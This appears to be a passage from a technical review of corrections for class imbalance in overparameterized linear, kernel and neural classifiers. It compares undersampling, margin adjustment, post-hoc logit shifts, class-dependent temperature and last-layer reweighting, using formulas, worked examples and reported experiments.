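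*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) analyses a similar effect in networks that learn their own features. Earlier theories of such networks gave the noise the same distribution in every class, so fitting it could only hurt. Xu and Chen let the distribution depend on the class. The apparent noise in an example then contains information about its class, and a network that fits it can become more accurate on long-tailed data.

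A 2026 experiment on ImageNet-LT supports the same conclusion, since suppressing memorization lowered accuracy on classes with fewer than about 80 examples. In Sagawa and colleagues' data, by contrast, the details that large models memorized about the minority did not generalize to new examples.

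## Corrections that work and what they show about the cause

In Mor and Carmon's model, minority errors come from majority noise in the weights and from a learned offset. Corrections affect these two causes differently, so their effects help test the explanation. The table gives the minority error in the running example (5 minority examples, 500 majority examples and s = 1) as the number of features tends to infinity.

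| Correction | Offsets fixed at zero | Learned offsets (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | tends to 100% |
| Undersampling the majority to 5 examples | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Margin adjustment | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Shifting the offsets after training | practically zero | 1.0% |

The last two rows assume the best possible settings. All three corrections give the two classes equal error, so the majority error rises from nearly zero to the figure shown.

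### Undersampling

Undersampling discards majority examples at random. It adds no information about the minority class, yet it lowers the minority error from 41 to 5.7 percent in the example without offsets. So a shortage of minority examples can't account for most of the original error.

Undersampling helps because it shrinks the majority sum, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio for a new minority example from 5/√505 (0.22) to 5/√10 (1.58). It also fixes the other fault, because the learned offset gap is zero when the classes have equal sizes.

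Discarding majority-class examples leaves the classifier with much less information about that class. Margin adjustment avoids this problem, and by Mor and Carmon's formula, discarding examples never helps a classifier with well-chosen margin factors.

### Margin adjustment

Let f_k be the score of class k for an example whose true class is y. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of the sum of exp(f_k − f_y) over all classes. Margin adjustment divides every score difference by a factor δ_y that depends on the example's true class:

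loss = log Σ_k exp((f_k − f_y)/δ_y)

An example from a class with a factor δ_y of 10 needs a score gap ten times as large to reach the same loss. In the limit of long training, the margin problem requires a gap of at least δ_y instead of 1, so minority classes should have larger factors.

Without offsets, the difference between the two weight vectors tends to

w_min − w_maj = δ_min S_min − δ_maj S_maj

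where S_min and S_maj are the class sums. Factors inversely proportional to class size turn these sums into averages, which have equal signals and noise variances proportional to 1/5 and 1/500. The error is then

Q(1/√(1/5 + 1/500)) = Q(2.2), or 1.3 percent

Almost all the remaining noise comes from the five minority examples, so even an unlimited supply of majority examples would barely lower the error.

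If the signal strengths differ and there are no offsets, the best factors are inversely proportional to s_k N_k. If the offset is nearly unconstrained, margin adjustment mostly moves the boundary, but the weights contain little majority noise even before the adjustment.

### Why multiplicative changes survive long training

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combined several corrections in one formula, the vector-scaling loss. For two classes and a score gap m, it is

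ω_y log(1 + exp(ι_y − Δ_y m))

Here ω_y is a class weight, ι_y is an additive constant, and Δ_y is a multiplicative factor equal to 1/δ_y in the notation above. When m is large, the loss is close to

exp(−(Δ_y m − ι_y − log ω_y))

The fixed shifts ι_y and log ω_y become negligible as the score gap grows, but the factor Δ_y still matters because it changes the exponent in proportion to the gap.

Kini and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers on any separable two-class training set. They minimize the loss under a limit on the length of the weight vector. As they relax the limit, the solution converges in direction to a max-margin classifier whose minority gap must be Δ_maj/Δ_min times the majority gap. The class weights and constants do not affect this direction. They also extend the theorem to gradient descent with infinitesimal steps.

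The earlier set of 505 examples, all at right angles, shows how slowly the effect appears. With a factor δ, an example's coefficient after training time t is

a = δ log(1 + t/δ²)

The table compares a minority factor of 100 with a minority class weight of 100. The majority value is 1 in both cases.

| Training time t | Minority-to-majority coefficient ratio, class weight | Same ratio, margin factor |
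|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 1.67 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 33 |
| Limit | 1 | 100 |

The margin factor harms the minority early in training. Dividing the score gap for minority examples by 100 also divides their gradient by 100, so they have almost no effect at first. Kini and colleagues point out that, when all scores are zero, multiplicative factors have the same effect on the gradient as class weights of the same size. Since Δ_y has to be smaller for the minority, it initially acts like a class weight that favors the majority.

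Adding constants to a loss that already has multiplicative factors increases the minority gradient early in training, and the constants lose their influence later. In a simulation with 100 training examples, 300 features and a 10 percent minority, the loss with both constants and factors reached a low balanced error orders of magnitude faster than the loss with factors alone. Both losses converged toward the same classifier.

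### Shifting the offset after training

Post-hoc logit adjustment leaves the training loss unchanged. After ordinary training, it replaces each offset b_k with

b_k − ι_k

where ι_k is larger for larger classes. The weights don't change, so in the running example without offsets, majority examples still account for 99 percent of the weight vector's squared length. Even so, the minority error falls from 41 percent to practically zero.

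The reason is that the weights also contain the majority's own signal. In the units used earlier for class sums, the minority score minus the majority score is 5 ± 22.5 for a new minority example and −500 ± 22.5 for a new majority example. The original boundary at zero is only 0.22 standard deviations from the minority average. Moving the boundary to −247.5, halfway between the averages, puts it more than 11 standard deviations from both averages.

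After the shift, the classifier works mainly by recognising the majority and, since there are only two classes, assigning everything else to the minority. A weight vector made from the majority sum alone would do almost as well.

This result qualifies the explanation based on majority noise. The noise causes errors only because the boundary is so close to the minority average. Either reducing the noise or moving the boundary can remove most of the errors, so the success of one correction doesn't show that it fixed the only cause.

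With learned offsets, the best shift cancels the offset gap of 0.98 almost exactly. An error of about 1 percent remains because the small majority coefficients keep most of the majority signal out of the weights, along with the majority noise. Noise from the five minority examples then limits accuracy, as it does with margin adjustment.

Mor and Carmon prove that, when signal strengths are equal, a well-chosen shift is always at least as good as margin adjustment. They also prove that the shift's error falls as training keeps the offsets closer to zero, so in their model it is best to train without offsets and add them afterwards.

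The advantage of shifting depends on a strong majority signal. If the majority's signal strength in the running example is 0.1 instead of 1, the best shift without learned offsets has an error of 11 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for margin adjustment. Margin adjustment also did better than shifting in simulations by Mor and Carmon, which used classes of 5, 50, 100 and 200 examples and signals that weakened from 0.5 to 0.1 as class size increased.

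### How large the shift should be

Training accuracy can't show where to place the boundary. With 100,000 features and no learned offsets, the best shift is about 0.30, but every training example has a score gap of 1, so all the training predictions are correct before and after the shift. Choosing the size of the shift therefore requires held-out examples or a theory of the score distribution.

The usual rule sets ι_k = τ log N_k and tunes τ. With learned offsets and very many features, Mor and Carmon find that ι_k should instead be proportional to N_k. The two rules are equivalent for two classes, because tuning τ can produce any gap between the offsets. But for three classes of 5, 50 and 500 examples, the logarithmic rule spaces the offsets equally, while the proportional rule makes the second gap ten times as large as the first.

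The shift needed also depends on the scale of the scores. Gradient descent keeps enlarging the scores on separable data, so a shift that works after a short training run becomes too small after a longer one unless it grows with the weights.

### Two minority classes

Suppose the example has a second minority class, also with 5 examples and s = 1. The probability that a new example from one minority class scores higher for the other is

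Q(5/√(5 + 5)) = 5.7 percent

None of the corrections in the table changes this figure. They all treat classes of equal size and signal strength alike, so the difference between the two minority weight vectors remains proportional to the difference between their class sums. The majority examples can't help, because their centre is at right angles to both minority centres.

Shifting the offsets can still remove almost all confusion with the majority, leaving a total minority error of about 5.7 percent. Undersampling the majority to 5 examples gives an error of about 10 percent, because each minority example is then equally likely to be mistaken for either of two other classes.

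The two minority classes are confused with each other because they have few examples, not because of the imbalance. Doubling each to 10 examples would reduce this confusion to 1.3 percent. The near-perfect result for two classes is therefore a special case, because recognising the majority is then enough to identify the minority.

### Where class-dependent temperature fails

Class-dependent temperature is a close relative of margin adjustment. It divides each class's score by that class's own factor:

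loss = log Σ_k exp(f_k/δ_k − f_y/δ_y)

In margin adjustment, by contrast, every score in an example's loss has the same factor, which depends on the example's true class.

With two classes and no offsets, class-dependent temperature has no effect on the limiting predictions. The margin constraints involve the weights only through

v = w_1/δ_1 − w_2/δ_2

and require the same margin on v from both classes, so v is the ordinary max-margin direction. The shortest weight vectors that produce v are a positive multiple of v for class 1 and a negative multiple for class 2. Their difference therefore points along v whatever the factors are.

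Behnia, Kini and colleagues (2023) prove the same equivalence in *On the Implicit Geometry of Cross-Entropy Parameterizations for Label-Imbalanced Data*. Kini and colleagues call the multiplicative loss in their two-class theorem "class-dependent temperature", but that loss is the two-class version of margin adjustment.

With three or more classes, class-dependent temperature does change the classifier, but the loss can reach zero while the classifier still misclassifies training examples. Suppose an example scores 2 for its true class, whose factor is 1, and 3 for a rival class, whose factor is 4. Training divides each score by its class's factor, so the gap is 2 − 3/4 = 1.25, which satisfies the margin constraint. Prediction uses the unscaled scores, so the classifier chooses the rival class.

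Class-dependent temperature is also limited in how much majority noise it can suppress. Suppose there are c classes and, as intended, larger classes have smaller factors. Mor and Carmon prove that when the classifier compares the two smallest classes, the method reduces the relative noise from the larger one by less than a factor of c/2, a limit that margin adjustment does not have.

For classes of 5, 500 and 5,000 examples, with s = 1 and no offsets, the bound implies at least a 37 percent chance that a new example from the smallest class scores higher for the 500-example class than for its own. The figure for margin adjustment is 1.3 percent. Mor and Carmon prove that with three or more classes, class-dependent temperature in some cases has a worst-class error arbitrarily close to 50 percent whatever its factors, while margin adjustment has an error close to zero. Their proof uses class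 sizes that increase steeply and signals that are weaker for larger classes.

### Kernel classifiers on CIFAR-10

Mor and Carmon also tried the corrections in their kernel experiments on CLIP features of CIFAR-10 images. Each image has 512 features, and the kernel measures the similarity of two images as

exp(−|x − x′|²/(2ζ²))

When the width ζ is small, different images have little similarity, much like random examples in very many dimensions.

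The experiments used two sets of class sizes. In the first, sizes rose by a roughly constant factor from 5 to 500 images. In the second, the smallest class still had 5 images but the next smallest had 100, a jump that the theory predicts will be harder for class-dependent temperature to handle.

Many of the predictions held. Class-dependent temperature, like plain cross-entropy, had a high worst-class error, while margin adjustment and shifted offsets did well. At the kernel width that best matched the theory, the best settings were close to the predicted ones, with margin factors proportional to 1/N_k and shifts proportional to N_k. At larger widths, the best settings moved away from these values.

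On MNIST and FashionMNIST, class-dependent temperature failed at every tested width when the second-smallest class was much larger than the smallest. The predicted factors worked well for margin adjustment with learned offsets, but the predictions for offset shifts and for margin adjustment without offsets were less accurate than on CIFAR-10. MNIST and FashionMNIST also fit the model's assumptions less closely.

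### Fine-tuned CLIP networks

The theory was less successful when Mor and Carmon trained all the layers of CLIP. They used three subsets of CIFAR-10:

- 1,000 airplanes, 500 cats and 5 horses
- 1,000 airplanes, 500 cats, 300 deer and 5 horses
- all ten classes, with between 5 and 500 images each

Training lasted 1,000 passes through the data. Class-dependent temperature performed about as well as margin adjustment, even though the theory predicts that it will have particular difficulty when class size drops steeply among only three or four classes. It was more sensitive than margin adjustment to the choice of factors and, as predicted, did not reach zero training error. Shifts proportional to class size did slightly better than logarithmic shifts on the ten-class dataset but worse on the other two.

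Mor and Carmon suggest that the disagreement arises because the networks trained for a finite time and because some losses may lead to better features than others. The starting point may also matter, since CLIP could already recognise horses before fine-tuning and so did not have to learn the class from the five training images alone.

### Additive and multiplicative losses in trained networks

Other network experiments also conflict with the limiting theory. Kini and colleagues compared losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100. The additive loss includes its constants during training, unlike post-hoc adjustment, and the combined loss also uses multiplicative factors. The figures are balanced accuracies.

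| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Additive constants | Class-dependent temperature | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 71.9% | 80.8% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, step | 62.7% | 78.2% | 73.3% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 38.8% | 42.9% | 42.6% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-100, step | 39.5% | 45.7% | 44.1% | 46.5% |

Additive constants matched or beat class-dependent temperature on every dataset, even though they should be useless in the limit. The networks were probably far from that limit. In one run on long-tailed CIFAR-10, training accuracy after 200 passes was only about 93 percent with class-dependent temperature, compared with 97 percent with additive constants. With 300 passes, both training accuracies were higher and the two balanced accuracies were very close. All the figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Kini and colleagues tuned the losses on the same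 images they used to measure accuracy.

The order was different on Waterbirds, where the small groups are birds on a misleading background. After 300 passes, worst-group accuracy was 68.1 percent with cross-entropy, 70.1 percent with additive constants and 75.4 percent with multiplicative factors. This order fits the theory better, although the groups are not classes.

Class weights also still have some effect in networks that train for a limited time. In the CIFAR-100-LT experiments by Wang and colleagues, square-root weights raised accuracy by 0.8 points over plain cross-entropy at an imbalance ratio of 100 but lowered it by 1.1 points at a ratio of 200. These mixed results suggest that plain reweighting is an unreliable correction.

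Behnia and colleagues examined the last layer of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 10. Under cross-entropy, the majority classes had longer weight vectors than the minority classes. Class weights and additive constants barely changed this. The multiplicative corrections, margin adjustment and class-dependent temperature, could make the lengths equal, although equal lengths do not guarantee equal test error.

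The best margin factors also depend on whether the features are fixed. In the model where training can choose features freely, Behnia and colleagues find that factors proportional to 1/√N_k restore the symmetric arrangement of classes. For test error with fixed features, Mor and Carmon's result supports 1/N_k instead. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the minority factor would be 10 times the majority factor under the first rule and 100 times under the second.

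### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining keeps the earlier layers of a trained network fixed and trains a new final layer, often on held-out data. If the new layer can't fit all of these examples, the loss can't reach zero for both classes at once. Past some point, lowering the loss on one class raises it on the other, so class weights should matter again.

Stromberg and colleagues analysed this case for two Gaussian classes with opposite centres. Their model uses squared loss and lets the numbers of features and examples grow in a fixed ratio. Let φ be the number of features d divided by the number of retraining examples n, and let π_min and π_maj be the class shares. The minority weight that makes the two error rates equal is

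ω = (2π_maj − φ) / (2π_min − φ)

Multiplying both parts by n/2 gives

ω = (N_maj − d/2) / (N_min − d/2)

The balancing weight is the ordinary ratio of class frequencies when d is tiny compared with both class sizes, and larger otherwise. Under squared loss, an example affects the model's parameters in proportion to its remaining training error, and fitting noise reduces that error. At the balancing weight, this reduces each class's influence by the equivalent of d/2 examples. That is a larger share of the smaller class, which therefore needs a larger weight to compensate.

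With 100 minority and 900 majority examples, the frequency ratio is 9, but 100 features require a weight of 17. For centres two standard deviations apart, solving Stromberg and colleagues' equations gives these errors:

| Method | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| No class weight | 85% | 0.3% |
| Weight of 9 | 27% | 17% |
| Weight of 17 | 23% | 23% |
| Undersampling to 100 examples per class | 28% | 28% |

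Reweighting beats undersampling here because it uses all 1,000 examples to estimate the weights.

The formula applies only when d, the number of features, is less than twice the number of minority examples. In this example, the required weight rises to 161 at 190 features and grows without limit as the number of features approaches 200. Beyond that point, no weight makes the two error rates equal in Stromberg and colleagues' simulations, and the best choice is to keep increasing the weight. The two regimes are connected because the classifier needs ever larger weights as it gains more freedom to fit the minority examples.

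When the formula applies, Stromberg and colleagues prove that the weight it gives minimizes worst-class error if raising the minority weight always lowers minority error and raises majority error. This held in most of their simulations. But if the class centres are very far apart, worst-class error is lowest at a smaller weight. Even training without class weights then does better than the balancing weight, although both errors are tiny.

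### CelebA and CIFAR-10 tests

To test the formula, Stromberg and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34 with cross-entropy and then retrained its last layer with squared loss. They repeated the retraining on ten random subsets for each sample size.

The layer had at least 128 features, too many for the formula to apply to their smallest samples. Most of the variation lay in a few directions, though, so they replaced d with the number of principal components that captured 99 percent of the variance. This gave 3 dimensions for CelebA and 2 for trucks and airplanes in CIFAR-10. The formula then predicts the following weights:

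| Task | Minority share | Retraining examples | Frequency ratio | Predicted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, straight hair | 21% | 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| CelebA, straight hair | 21% | 20 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, airplanes against trucks | 9% | 90 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10, airplanes against trucks | 9% | 20 | 10.1 | 21.5 |

On both datasets, smaller samples needed a larger minority weight, as predicted. With 20 CelebA examples, the predicted weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the frequency ratio. The predicted weight was also close to the best weight on CIFAR-10, although a sample of 20 contained only one or two airplanes and the results varied considerably. With 1,000 CelebA examples, neither rule gave the best weight. Stromberg and colleagues suggest that the validation and test images differed slightly or that the network's features did not generalize well enough.

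The 99 percent cut-off is a rule of thumb, and a different cut-off would change the predicted weights. Still, the formula agreed with one further experiment, on deer and horses with a 17 percent minority. The features had 9 effective dimensions, so with 20 examples the formula had no solution. In the experiment, no weight up to 60 made the two error rates equal.
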